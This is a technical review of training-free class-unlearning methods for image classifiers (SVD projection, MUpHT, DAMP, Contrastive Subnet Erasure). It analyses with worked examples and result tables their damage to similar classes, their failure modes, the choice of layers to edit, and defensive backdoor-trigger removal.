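Cats and dogs both have fur and four legs, so a CIFAR-10 network responds to photographs of them with many of the same features. An edit to the weights that is meant to remove the cat class has to either keep these shared features, which leaves part of the class in the network, or weaken them for dogs too.

The SVD method removes the fraction λ_f(1 − λ_r) of every image's component along each direction, where λ_f and λ_r are the direction's forget-space and retain-space weights. Suppose the forget class is cat. One direction, such as a fur texture, holds 30% of the squared length of both cat and dog activations, and the other eight retain classes don't use it. Its share is then 30% in the forget sample but about 3% in the retain sample, because dogs make up a ninth of that sample. With the CIFAR-10 coefficients (α_r = 100, α_f = 3), the edit removes 13% of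 the feature.

On ImageNet, each class makes up only about a thousandth of the retain sample, so features that a few classes share get much less protection. Suppose the forget class is a dog breed that shares the 30% direction with five similar breeds. With the coefficients for ViT-B/16 (α_r = 100, α_f = 10), the edit removes 70% of the feature. If all 118 dog breeds in ImageNet shared it, the edit would remove only 17%. The method should therefore protect features common to all dogs much better than those shared by only a few similar breeds.

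### The Tibetan Terrier test

Kodge and colleagues removed "Tibetan Terrier" from networks trained on ImageNet and measured accuracy on the five classes the network most often confused with it. ViT-B/16 had labelled about 10% of Tibetan Terriers as Shih Tzus and 8% as Lhasa Apsos, two other long-haired breeds. The table gives accuracies in percent. In the transformers' names, L stands for large and H for huge.

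| Network | All classes, original | Retain classes, edited | Five confused classes, original | Five confused classes, edited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG11 | 68.61 | 65.29 | 63.6 | 14.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.01 | 78.92 | 80.8 | 54.4 |
| ViT-L/16 | 78.83 | 78.61 | 79.6 | 68.0 |
| ViT-H/14 | 85.48 | 83.91 | 69.6 | 25.6 |
| ViT-B/32 | 73.48 | 70.25 | 67.6 | 30.4 |
| ViT-L/32 | 75.00 | 73.47 | 79.2 | 54.0 |

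None of the edited networks labelled any Tibetan Terrier correctly. But after the edit, VGG11 also labelled only 36 of the 250 validation images in the five confused classes correctly, down from 159 before.

The loss on these five classes barely affects retain accuracy, lowering the average over 999 classes by only 0.25 points. VGG11's retain accuracy fell by 3.3 points, so most of the loss came from other classes. If the rest had all come from the other 112 retained dog breeds, they would have lost about 27 points each on average, but the published per-class figures cover only the five.

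The grid search has the same weakness because its score uses this average. For VGG11, sparing all five neighbours would raise the score by about 0.25 points, but leaving just 0.4% of the Tibetan Terriers recognisable would lower it by the same amount. The search can therefore select an edit that damages several similar classes in order to stop the model recognising the last few images of the forgotten one. Scoring the most confused classes separately would be a simple but untested remedy.

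The damage varied widely between networks, and neither size nor accuracy predicts it. The five classes lost 11.6 points in ViT-L/16 but 44 in ViT-H/14, the largest and most accurate network. The coefficients don't explain the variation either. VGG11's coefficients (α_r = 3000, α_f = 30) would remove only 17% of the feature shared with five breeds, yet the neighbouring classes lost the most accuracy in that network. VGG11 may rely on the same features for more of these breeds.

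Experiments with other unlearning methods support the idea that the network itself matters. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) tests three methods, none of them a projection edit, on models that differ in how much structure the forgotten and retained knowledge share. At equal forgetting, the model with the most overlap lost about four times as much retained performance as the models with the least under two of the methods, and 1.3 times as much under the third.

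### Looking for damage among the neighbours

Methods that train the network further also harm similar classes. In *Cross-Domain Generalization in Machine Unlearning via Label-Conditioned Energy Magnitude Regularization* (2026), forgetting tigers cut accuracy on lions by 75%, and forgetting scissors cut accuracy on pliers by 46%. The class nearest to the forgotten one always lost the most accuracy. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) reports that every algorithm it tested did worse when the forget and retain sets overlapped more in the network's internal features. Subspace methods make this problem easier to analyse because they define the retain and forget spaces explicitly.

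In *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) divide the retained data into an adjacent set, which is closely related to the forgotten data, and a remote set. They report accuracy on each set. For example, if a network that sorts CIFAR-100 images into 20 superclasses has to forget one of the five classes in a superclass, the other four form the adjacent set.

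Where no such grouping exists, the network's features can supply one. In *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026) match each forgotten image to the retained image whose features point in the most similar direction. Accuracy on these nearest images shows damage that the overall average would hide. They delete random images, so they search within the forgotten image's class. Class unlearning would require searching the other classes instead.

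### Leaving a class out of the retain sample

Without dogs in the retain sample, the fur direction in the first example has a retain weight of zero, and the edit removes 56% of the feature instead of 13%.

Kodge and colleagues removed "cat" from a VGG11 trained on CIFAR-10 nine times, each time leaving a different class out of the retain sample. Forget accuracy was zero in every run.

| Class left out | Confusion with cat (%) | Change in its accuracy (points) |
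| --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 8.0 | −13.7 |
| Bird | 3.1 | +0.2 |
| Frog | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Deer | 1.9 | −0.4 |
| Airplane | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Horse | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Truck | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Ship | 0.3 | −1.7 |
| Automobile | 0.2 | +0.3 |

Only omitting dogs did serious harm. Even then, retain accuracy was 92.36%, compared with 93.7% to 93.9% in the other runs, so a user who checked only the average might not have noticed. Dogs were also the class most confused with cats, but confusion did not predict how much the other classes lost. Birds were the second most confused with cats and lost nothing, while ships were the second least confused and lost 1.7 points. A loss of that size is fewer than 20 of a class's 1,000 test images.

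A user who cannot sample every class should first collect images of the classes most similar to the forget class. The user can identify these classes with images of the forget class alone, because the Tibetan Terrier test measured confusion as the percentage of Tibetan Terriers that the network gave another breed's label. If the user can't sample the most confused class, the edit is risky, and good retain accuracy on the available classes would not reveal damage to the missing one.

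But including a neighbour in the retain sample does not always protect it. On ImageNet, the sample contained one image of every retained class, and the breeds closest to the Tibetan Terrier still lost much of their accuracy. Extra images of these breeds would increase their share of the sample. In the ViT-B/16 example, using ten images of each of the five neighbours instead of one would cut the removed fraction from 70% to 33%. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it would presumably leave more of the forgotten class in place.

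### Forgetting random images

Overlap is greatest when the images to forget are a random part of the training set. Kodge and colleagues acknowledge that their method would need modification for this task.

For random images, MUpHT edits middle layers instead of the last one, and it removes directions whose singular values fall below a threshold instead of the leading ones. *pH-Strips for Selective Forgetting* argues that the images to forget and the images to keep are too alike for the leading directions to separate them, but that weaker directions may contain details specific to individual images.

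The paper tests this on ResNet18 by forgetting a random 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, and averages the results over ten trials. For comparison, it includes SalUn, a gradient method that concentrates its changes on the weights most important for the forgotten images. The average gap is the mean difference from the retrained network across four measures: error on forgotten images, accuracy on retained training images, test accuracy and a membership inference score.

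| Method | Error on forgotten images (%) | Error on retained training images (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Average gap | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining | 5.24 | 0 | 94.26 | 0 | 44.56 |
| SalUn | 2.85 | 0.38 | 93.93 | 1.15 | 2.74 |
| MUpHT, weak directions | 1.49 | 1.11 | 92.76 | 2.84 | 0.42 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.63 | 0.12 | 94.06 | 3.78 | 2.45 |

The paper describes MUpHT's result as close to the baseline, and its average gap is smaller than fine-tuning's. But the edited network misclassified 1.49% of the forgotten images and 1.11% of the retained ones. That is a difference of 0.4 points, compared with 5.2 after retraining and 2.5 with SalUn. MUpHT seems to have made the network slightly worse on all images, and only a little more so on the ones it was meant to forget.

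### The criticism that subspaces rarely separate cleanly

SUN, a training-free method that Qian and colleagues proposed in 2024, removes a small subspace associated with the forgotten data. *Supplementary Materials for CLUE*, which accompanies a paper at the WACV 2026 computer vision conference, argues that SUN's "reliance on clean subspace separation" limits it when forgotten and retained knowledge are entangled.

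The objection applies differently to the SVD method, which estimates a retain space specifically to deal with overlap. The Tibetan Terrier test shows that this precaution can fail, so a weaker version of the criticism holds. However, the supplement gives no experimental results for SUN, and CLUE has trouble with retained classes too. CLUE fine-tunes a few important weights, using only forgotten images. With a small ResNet on CIFAR-100, its accuracy on retained training images was 68.1%, compared with 87.8% after retraining. On CIFAR-10 with a transformer, the retained images nearest the boundary between two classes changed label most often.

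### Backdoor triggers

Backdoors are a more extreme case of overlap. An attacker manipulates training images to plant a hidden rule in a classifier, which then assigns the attacker's chosen label to any image with a certain trigger pattern. Removing the backdoor means breaking the link between the trigger and the label while preserving the classifier's ability to recognize real images of that class.

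Yu (2026), in *InstantForget*, used projection to try to remove backdoor triggers from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Projection had an unusual advantage in this test because it could use pairs of activations from the same images with and without the trigger. It largely removed a small patch trigger, cutting the attack's success rate to 14%, but three triggers that spread over the whole image still worked 68% to 94% of the time.

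In all four cases, SVD found a direction almost parallel to the classifier's weights for the target class. Removing it lowers the target score of both pictures with the trigger and genuine members of the class. A picture changes label only if the drop in its target score, together with any rise in the best competing score, exceeds the target's original lead. For the three spread-out triggers, that lead was usually too large. Yu also tried an edit modelled on DAMP, but it barely reduced the attacks. That edit changed only the last layer and set its strength by a rule designed for removing classes, so its failure is weak evidence of how DAMP performs in its intended use.

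Class unlearning is easier in one respect, because the model no longer needs to recognise the target class. But removing a direction can still damage a neighbouring class that relies on nearly the same direction, even if the method finds the target's direction accurately.

### Would retraining harm the neighbours too?

Some of this damage from the SVD method may be unavoidable. A network retrained without Tibetan Terriers might also be worse at recognising Lhasa Apsos, because it would have fewer long-haired dogs to learn from. In that case, part of the edited network's drop in accuracy would bring it closer to the retrained network.

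A method can reach zero forget accuracy without lowering accuracy on similar classes. The harm to those classes comes from removing features. Blocking the "Tibetan Terrier" output instead changes the label only of images that the network would have called Tibetan Terriers. For a Lhasa Apso, that label was already wrong, so accuracy on every retained class stays the same or rises.

Retraining tends to have a similar effect to blocking, at least on average. When Hatami and colleagues removed single CIFAR-10 classes from a five-layer convolutional network, retain accuracy rose from 89.60% to 90.70% with retraining and 90.90% with blocking. When they removed two classes together, it rose from 89.66% to 92.94% with retraining and 93.04% with blocking. The gain from blocking comes entirely from images that the network had mistaken for the forgotten class, most of which belong to neighbouring classes.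 The gain from retraining probably comes mostly from the same images, though one neighbour could lose accuracy even when the average rises. On CIFAR-100, retraining changed retain accuracy by only 0.3 points, so gains on neighbours may be small when there are many classes.

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, measure damage relative to a retrained network, which separates avoidable harm from harm that retraining would also cause. They used gradient ascent and training on random labels to remove the digit 9 from networks trained on MNIST. Accuracy fell furthest below the retrained network's on the digits most similar to 9. They also deleted half of the "couch" images from CIFAR-100. On the whole test set, one method, which estimates how the deletion would have changed the weights, came within 0.6 points of the retrained network's accuracy, but it was 17.6 points worse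 on couches.

Their analysis of gradient ascent also suggests why projection might behave similarly. They show that, in a linear model with one deleted example, the extra squared error on a retained example grows with the square of the inner product between the two examples. Projecting out a unit direction u changes a layer's output for an input x from Wx to Wx − (uᵀx)Wu. The squared size of this change is proportional to (uᵀx)², so the output changes more for images that more closely resemble the forgotten class.

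Without a retrained ImageNet network, Kodge and colleagues couldn't determine how much of the Tibetan Terrier damage was avoidable. On CIFAR-10, after cats were removed, dogs were the only remaining class that the edited VGG11 labelled less accurately than the original. Retraining produced gains elsewhere, so a retrained network is unlikely to lose 49 points on five retained breeds, as VGG11 did. If the goal is to match retraining, most of that loss therefore looks like an error of the edit. Some of it would be unavoidable if the goal were to erase every feature that helps to recognise Tibetan Terriers, because Lhasa Apsos share many of those features.

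## Variants that project differently

The SVD method needs images of the retain classes, two scaling coefficients and a decomposition of every layer. Two methods from 2026 each remove some of these requirements. MUpHT uses only images of the forget class and by default edits only the last layer. DAMP still uses images of the retain classes, but it reduces each class to its average activation.

### Removing the leading directions of the forget class

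MUpHT passes images of the forget class through the network, records the inputs to the chosen layer and applies SVD. It then replaces the layer's weights W with

W − W U_k U_kᵀ,

where the columns of U_k are the first k directions. This is an ordinary projection that removes k directions completely and leaves the others alone. The SVD method would make the same edit if all its retain-space weights were 0 and its forget-space weights were 1 for the first k directions and 0 for the rest.

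In the two-dimensional example, dog activations lie along (1, 0) and cat activations along (0.707, 0.707). MUpHT turns the cat activation into (0, 0) and the dog activation into (0.5, −0.5). With the same weights as before, (1, −1) for the dog score and (0, 1) for the cat score, the dog photo gets a dog score of 1 and a cat score of −0.5, so it is still labeled a dog. The cat photo gets 0 for both scores, so the biases determine its label.

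When MUpHT removes a single direction u, here the cat direction, from the last layer, the score of a class with weights w changes by −(uᵀx)(wᵀu). The first factor measures how far the image's activation x points along u, and the second measures how much the class's score depends on u. The second factor is usually largest for the cat class, so the edit mainly lowers the cat score, and lowers it most for images that resemble cats. Retained classes are at risk if their weights point along u. In the example, the dog image's activation loses half of its squared length, but its dog score stays the same because the dog weights are perpendicular to u.

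Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) had already published an equivalent edit, Erasing Space Concept, in *ESC*. Their method applies SVD to the forgotten images' features just before the classifier, drops the first p% of the directions and projects every feature vector onto the rest. Because the directions form a complete set, this subtracts each vector's component along the dropped directions. Multiplying that projection into the classifier's weights gives MUpHT's formula for the last layer.

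### How well MUpHT works

*pH-Strips for Selective Forgetting* reports these results, in percent, for removing one class at a time.

| Dataset | Network | Unlearning accuracy, MUpHT | Test accuracy, retrained | Test accuracy, MUpHT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 98.04 | 94.69 | 94.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | 97.56 | 94.19 | 94.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 95.65 | 93.69 | 93.69 |
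| CIFAR-10 | Swin-T | 99.93 | 80.85 | 80.65 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet50 | 98.07 | 74.19 | 75.17 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG16 | 98.21 | 69.58 | 69.67 |
| SVHN | ResNet18 | 98.59 | 95.97 | 95.06 |
| SVHN | ResNet50 | 97.36 | 95.95 | 95.92 |
| SVHN | VGG16 | 100.00 | 95.83 | 93.28 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet18 | 99.98 | 65.41 | 62.96 |

In eight of the ten rows, test accuracy is within a percentage point of retraining, even though the method uses no retained images. Forgetting is often slightly incomplete, and VGG16 still recognised more than 4% of the forgotten images on CIFAR-10. The two networks that lost more than two points of test accuracy also forgot most completely. Removing more directions would produce both effects, but the paper doesn't report how many the method removed in each case.

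On Tiny ImageNet, fine-tuning came slightly closer to the retrained network than MUpHT did, with an average gap of 2.44 against 2.58 by the paper's own measure, although the paper states that MUpHT outperforms existing methods. Fine-tuning took 13 minutes and MUpHT about one second. MUpHT's main weakness in that test was accuracy on retained training images, which fell from 95.4% to 92.1%, while the retrained network classified all of them correctly.

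MUpHT can also remove several classes at once. After it removed ten CIFAR-100 classes from ResNet18, the network recognised none of the forgotten images, and test accuracy was 68.88%, compared with 69.48% for retraining.

Lee and colleagues' results for the same kind of edit vary more. With one CIFAR-10 class removed from a small convolutional network, forget accuracy was still 10.7%. With ten CIFAR-100 classes removed from ResNet-18, it was 0.5%, but retain accuracy was 74.2%, against 78.9% for retraining. With twenty Tiny ImageNet classes removed from a vision transformer, forget accuracy was 0.03% and retain accuracy was 90.6%, slightly above the original 90.2%. The retraining figures printed for Tiny ImageNet are probably a copying error, because they are identical to those for CIFAR-10. Lee and colleagues improved the first two results by training a mask that removes only some entries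 of each direction. That version removed the CIFAR-10 class completely, but it needs gradient steps.

MUpHT did much worse on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its features with those of each class name. On Oxford Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds, unlearning accuracy rose from 26.61% to only 65.01%, so the model still recognised about a third of the images it was meant to forget. Test accuracy fell from 72.4% to 69.0%. The three other methods in this comparison were even less effective at unlearning, with unlearning accuracies between 33% and 55%.

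CLIP's training may explain the result. A network trained to separate classes tends to give each class its own strong direction in the last layer. CLIP did not learn these breeds as a fixed list of labels, so the strongest direction for one breed may mostly represent what all pet photographs have in common. Removing that direction would leave much of the information that distinguishes the breeds.

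### How many directions to remove

The same paper calls MUpHT a "hyperparameter-free alternative" to methods that need tuning, but the user still has to choose a layer and the number of directions, from 1 to 10. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, the number of directions had a small effect.

| Forgotten images used | Directions removed | Unlearning accuracy | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1 | 97.12 | 75.10 |
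| 5 | 2 | 97.78 | 75.04 |
| 5 | 5 | 98.67 | 74.78 |
| 450 | 1 | 99.56 | 75.52 |
| 450 | 2 | 99.12 | 75.08 |
| 450 | 5 | 100.00 | 74.36 |

With 450 images, removing five directions instead of one raised unlearning accuracy by 0.4 points and lowered test accuracy by 1.2. Lee and colleagues tested removing from 1.7% to 50% of all the directions on CIFAR-100. Over that range, the harmonic mean of retain accuracy and 100 minus forget accuracy fell from 96.5 to 93.0 on test images. If forgetting was complete in both cases, retain accuracy fell from about 93% to 87%, so the classifier was still usable with half of the directions removed. A user who always removed one direction would rarely get much worse results, at least in ordinary classifiers, though "hyperparameter-free" is still too strong a description.

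To use MUpHT inside a transformer's attention layers, *pH-Strips for Selective Forgetting* applies SVD to the layer's outputs, such as Q = W_qX, and then replaces W_q with W_q − W_qUUᵀ. The directions in U belong to the output, but multiplying W_q by UUᵀ on the right removes them from the input. Removing them from the output would require W_q − UUᵀW_q. Both versions run without an error because W_q is square. Even if the code contains this mistake, it should not affect the classifier results above, which come from editing the last layer.

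### Removing what the retained averages do not explain

At each layer that DAMP edits, let μ_f be the forget class's average activation, and let the retain classes' averages be the columns of a matrix R. DAMP finds the part of μ_f that no combination of the retained averages can reproduce,

d = μ_f − RR⁺μ_f,

where R⁺ is the pseudoinverse of R, which makes RR⁺ the projection onto the span of the retained averages. It scales this residual to length one, q = d/‖d‖, and replaces the weights with

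W(I − α q qᵀ).

The strength α ranges from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which removes the direction completely. To forget several classes, DAMP calculates one residual for each class, makes the residuals perpendicular to one another and removes them all with the same α.

In the example, the residual of the cat average is (0, 0.707), so q is (0, 1). At full strength, the cat activation becomes (0.707, 0) and the dog activation stays at (1, 0).

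| Method | Cat activation after the edit | Dog activation after the edit | Cat photo: dog score, cat score | Dog photo: dog score, cat score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVD method | (0.707, 0) | (1, −0.5) | 0.71, 0 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| MUpHT | (0, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) | 0, 0 | 1, −0.5 |
| DAMP, full strength | (0.707, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.71, 0 | 1, 0 |

DAMP gives the cat photo the same scores as the SVD method without changing the dog's scores. Because q is perpendicular to the average activation of every retained class, the edit leaves each of those classes' average output from that layer unchanged, at any strength. Outputs for individual dog photos can still change, because their activations differ from the dog average and the difference can have a component along q. Hatami and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits classes that are well described by their averages, and propose using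 subspaces instead of averages for classes that vary in more complicated ways.

### How strongly DAMP edits each stage

DAMP edits the layer that receives the output of each of the network's five stages. If the stage's logistic classifier tells forgotten images from retained ones with an accuracy of a on images held out from its training, the strength at stage ℓ is

α = (2a − 1) · ℓ/5,

with 2a − 1 set to zero when it is negative. An accuracy of 0.95 at stage 3 gives 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Even a perfect classifier gives a strength of only 0.2 at stage 1, while at stage 5 it gives 1. In the example, a strength of 0.54 would be just enough, leaving the cat photo with a dog score of 0.38 and a cat score of 0.33.

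The formula treats an accuracy of 0.5 as guessing, which would be wrong for a classifier trained on the raw data. Labeling every CIFAR-10 image "retained" would be right 90% of the time, and the formula would turn this into 0.8. Hatami and colleagues avoid this by giving the two groups equal total weight during training, so always answering "retained" is no better than guessing.

However, they describe no such balancing for the accuracy itself. Suppose the classifier recognises 60% of cats and 95% of the other images. With one cat for every nine other images, its accuracy is 91.5%, so 2a − 1 is 0.83. Weighting the two rates equally would give 77.5%, and 2a − 1 would be 0.55. The strength can therefore depend mostly on how well the classifier recognises retained images, especially when the dataset has many classes.

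In a ResNet, the output of one stage goes into both the next convolutional layer and a shortcut around it. If DAMP edits only that layer, as its description suggests, the shortcut still carries the removed direction forward. The same applies to vision transformers. The edit at stage 5 has no such bypass, because only the classifier receives the final features.

### DAMP's accuracy

Hatami and colleagues tested DAMP on four datasets and three networks, including CNN-5, a small network with five convolutional layers. When removing one class, they averaged five runs, each with a different forget class. When removing several, they ran each test once, removing two classes each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, five from CIFAR-100 and ten from Tiny ImageNet. The table gives retain accuracy in percent. DAMP's forget accuracy was zero in every case.

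| Dataset and network | One class, retrained | One class, DAMP | Several classes, retrained | Several classes, DAMP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, CNN-5 | 99.51 | 99.47 | 99.65 | 99.37 |
| MNIST, ResNet-18 | 99.42 | 99.70 | 99.72 | 99.63 |
| MNIST, vision transformer | 98.95 | 99.18 | 98.77 | 99.17 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-5 | 90.70 | 90.33 | 92.94 | 90.34 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 85.96 | 86.20 | 87.96 | 83.92 |
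| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 76.88 | 76.47 | 79.10 | 80.16 |
| CIFAR-100, CNN-5 | 67.86 | 67.35 | 68.13 | 67.42 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 59.05 | 59.34 | 59.55 | 60.84 |
| CIFAR-100, vision transformer | 50.18 | 48.02 | 46.80 | 47.96 |
| Tiny ImageNet, CNN-5 | 54.85 | 50.38 | 54.69 | 34.68 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 53.12 | 52.80 | 53.15 | 52.12 |
| Tiny ImageNet, vision transformer | 37.57 | 37.51 | 37.07 | 37.40 |

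With one class removed, DAMP stayed within about half a point of retraining in ten of the twelve cases. Results were less consistent when several classes were removed. ResNet-18 lost four points on CIFAR-10, and CNN-5's retain accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell from 54.78% before the edit to 34.68%.

These networks were weak before unlearning. The original ResNet-18 had a retain accuracy of 59.65% on CIFAR-100, whereas Kodge and colleagues started from 76.64%. Forgetting is also easier in a weak network. The original vision transformer recognised only 20% of the test images in the single classes that DAMP removed from Tiny ImageNet.

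Hatami and colleagues cite the SVD method but did not test it. An indirect comparison favours DAMP. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, the SVD method ended about three points below retraining in Kodge's tests, while DAMP ended 0.3 points above retraining in Hatami's. However, the networks differed too much for this comparison to be reliable. For example, SSD's retain accuracy with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 was more than 20 points lower in Hatami's tests than in Kodge's.

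Blocking the forgotten class's output also gave a forget accuracy of zero in all these tests, usually with slightly better retain accuracy than DAMP. The two methods were also about equally accurate on images altered to cause errors. Under the stronger of two such attacks, retain accuracy was 65.1% with DAMP and 65.2% with blocking. Accuracy alone therefore gives no reason to prefer DAMP, so the argument for it depends on what happens in the hidden layers.

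### When no residual is left

DAMP's residual is zero if the retained averages span the layer's whole input space. The last layer of ResNet-18 receives 512 activations, and on ImageNet the 999 retained averages can span all 512 dimensions. Some combination of them then reproduces the forgotten average exactly. RR⁺ becomes the identity matrix, d is zero, and DAMP removes nothing, however different the forgotten class is from each of the others.

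The residual shrinks well before that point. If m retained averages pointed in random directions in n dimensions, about (n − m)/n of the forgotten average's squared length would lie outside their span. For the last layer of ResNet-18, this is 81% with CIFAR-100's 99 retained classes and 61% with Tiny ImageNet's 199. Real class averages are not random, but the fraction still reaches zero once they span the space.

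CNN-5 has only 128 inputs to its last layer. Removing ten Tiny ImageNet classes leaves 190 retained averages, more than enough to fill 128 dimensions, which is probably why DAMP failed there. ResNet-18 has 512 inputs to its last layer, and with the same classes removed it lost only about one point compared with retraining.

The edit may even have done harm in that last layer. DAMP skips a residual only if its length is below 10⁻⁸, and single-precision rounding errors can exceed this. DAMP would then scale the rounding error to length one and remove an essentially arbitrary direction. Since CNN-5 did forget the ten classes, edits in other layers must have had an effect, and they could also have damaged retained classes.

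Convolutional layers should reach this limit sooner than their size suggests. A 3 by 3 filter over 64 channels has 576 inputs, but DAMP averages its patches over all positions in the image. Each channel therefore contributes nine nearly equal averages, which differ only because of edge effects. The averages vary mainly in 64 dimensions, which the 99 retain classes of CIFAR-100 can nearly span. Projection then leaves a small edge effect, which DAMP edits as strongly as a real class feature. The low edit strength at early stages limits the damage.

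No ImageNet results for DAMP are available to test this prediction. A natural remedy would be to protect only the strong directions of the retained averages, or to weight the directions as the SVD method does, but either change would add another setting.

In some experiments, Hatami and colleagues added a constant to DAMP's strengths, so the claim that its strength rule has no settings to tune also needs qualifying. For the vision transformer on Tiny ImageNet, the constant was 3.0. The strongest edit would then have a strength of up to 4, at which I − αqqᵀ multiplies the component along q by −3, reversing and tripling it instead of removing it. In the example, the cat activation would become (0.707, −2.12). The classifier would not label this "cat", but it differs from a dog more than before. The good accuracy in that row of the table therefore isn't evidence for the method as described.

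### Comparing forgotten and retained variance

Another way to find class-specific directions is to look for those along which the forget class varies strongly and the retain classes do not. If A_f and A_r are matrices that summarise the two groups' activations, the direction v should maximise the ratio

(vᵀA_f v) / (vᵀA_r v).

This is a generalised Rayleigh quotient, and standard linear algebra finds the best directions without gradient steps. In the example, dogs contribute nothing along (0, 1), so the ratio is infinite and the method would give the same direction as DAMP. In practice, adding a small constant to the denominator keeps the ratio finite. *pH-Strips for Selective Forgetting* proposes a variant of MUpHT based on this ratio for cases where forgotten and retained features overlap.

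Contrastive Subnet Erasure, from Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Amnesia using Contrastive Subnet Erasure for Class Level Unlearning*, uses the same ratio in every block of the network, but it weakens whole channels instead of removing directions. It first rescales each channel to a standard spread and finds the directions with the highest ratios. A channel's score s adds up its squared share in these directions, each multiplied by the direction's ratio. The method then moves the channel's value h towards its average μ:

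h ← (1 − β)h + βμ, with β = (s − 0.1)/(s + 0.5),

where β is limited to values between 0 and 1. A channel with a score of 1 moves 60% of the way to its average, and one with a score of 10 moves 94%. The change is linear, so it can go into the next layer's weights and biases. Like the SVD method, this needs no gradients and makes one edit.

The average μ in this formula covers the forgotten and retained samples together. To remove "airplane" from CIFAR-10, Pramanik's team used all 5,000 airplane images but only about 1,000 others, so μ lies much closer to the airplane average. As written, the formula shifts the strongest airplane channels toward their airplane values in every image, which should make the airplane label more likely instead of less. Yet the reported forget accuracy was 2%, so the code may weight the two samples differently.

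The choice of retained images had a large effect on accuracy in this test, which used ResNet-18. Forget accuracy was 2% in every row.

| Retained images used | Retain accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 15% of birds and ships | 94% |
| 10% of birds and ships | 93% |
| 5% of birds and ships | 85% |
| 10% of trucks and cats | 81% |
| None | 76% |

Birds and ships share wings or open backgrounds with airplanes, so they show which features the edit must preserve. Pramanik and colleagues also removed eight of the ten classes at once, which left 6% forget accuracy and 90% retain accuracy, one point above retraining. Both retain accuracies are surprisingly low for a network that only has to distinguish two classes. In DAMP's test, which removed eight classes in sequence, the much smaller CNN-5 reached 98.2% retain accuracy, compared with 97.5% for retraining. The gap may come from which classes remained,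 since cats and dogs are harder to separate than ships and trucks. The paper's runtimes are also inconsistent, with eight minutes in one table and 8.5 seconds in another for what appears to be the same edit.

*Unmerge* (2026) builds forget and retain subspaces for each layer and measures how much they overlap. It then finds the weight change by minimising a quadratic function with a single minimum, again without gradients on the data. The user has only to set a scale, usually from accuracy on the forgotten images alone. *Unmerge* reports a better balance between forgetting and retention than gradient-based methods on ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer.

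### Which layers to edit

These methods differ in which layers they edit. The SVD method edits all the convolutional and linear layers, and forgetting weakened when Kodge's team left out the early ones. DAMP edits all five stages but concentrates on the deep ones. MUpHT edits only the last layer by default, and *pH-Strips for Selective Forgetting* tested that choice by editing one layer of VGG16 at a time on CIFAR-100. A retrained network had a test accuracy of 69.58%.

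| Edited layer | Unlearning accuracy | Accuracy on retained training images | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 (last) | 98.21 | 96.39 | 69.67 |
| 14 | 99.11 | 95.04 | 69.04 |
| 10 | 94.83 | 96.64 | 70.31 |
| 8 | 85.26 | 93.72 | 65.25 |

Editing layer 14 gave slightly better forgetting than editing the last layer, but slightly lower accuracy. Editing layer 8 gave worse forgetting and reduced accuracy more. The strongest directions in layer 8 probably describe features that many classes share, and MUpHT has no retain space to protect them.

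This is consistent with the SVD method's result because the two edits differ in strength. MUpHT removes its chosen direction completely, so editing one late layer can be enough. The SVD method removes only part of each direction. If a direction holds half of the forgotten images' squared length and 1% of the retained images', the CIFAR-10 coefficients remove about 37% of it. If the same feature passed through five layers that each removed this much, about 10% of it would remain. Real features change from layer to layer, but the calculation shows why skipping some of the edits can make the class recognisable again.

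Retained images also make it safer to edit early layers. Contrastive Subnet Erasure edits every block, and its accuracy on the retained classes fell to 76% without retained images. MUpHT edits the last layer without using retained images and loses little accuracy. A user who has only images of the forget class therefore has good reason to edit layers near the output.

DAMP's evidence for its depth rule is less direct. Hatami and colleagues varied the strength between 0 and 1.5 while removing "frog" from CIFAR-10 networks. Weak edits left frogs recognisable, and strong ones reduced retain accuracy by at most about three points in CNN-5 and less than two in ResNet-18. The test shows that strength matters, but not whether the early stages need editing. Comparing the full method with an edit at stage 5 alone would show whether the early edits are needed for accuracy. That comparison would not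 be enough for someone who also wants to change the hidden features, because editing only the last layer leaves all earlier features unchanged.

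## Comparison with the outputs of a retrained model

A classifier turns its scores z₁, z₂, … into probabilities with the softmax formula,

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

and its label is the class with the highest probability. Suppose a retrained network gives a cat photograph a probability of 0.7 for dog, 0.2 for deer and 0.1 for frog, while an edited network gives it 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Both networks label the cat a dog, but anyone who sees the probabilities can tell the networks apart.

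The stricter aim of class unlearning is to match all of these probabilities, and Kodge and colleagues adopt it by requiring the two networks to be functionally indistinguishable. A mismatch can reveal that the class was once in the training data. In a face recogniser, it could show that a particular person used to be in the system, even if the network never outputs that person's name.

### An attack that uses one number

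Kodge and colleagues tested their edited networks with a simple membership inference attack. It trains a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier, to separate training images of the retain classes ("members") from test images of the same classes ("non-members"). The SVM's only input for each image is the network's confidence in the target class, which presumably means the image's own label. The attack then runs the SVM on the training images of the forget class, and the score is the percentage it labels non-members. On both CIFAR datasets, original networks score close to 0 and retrained ones score 100.

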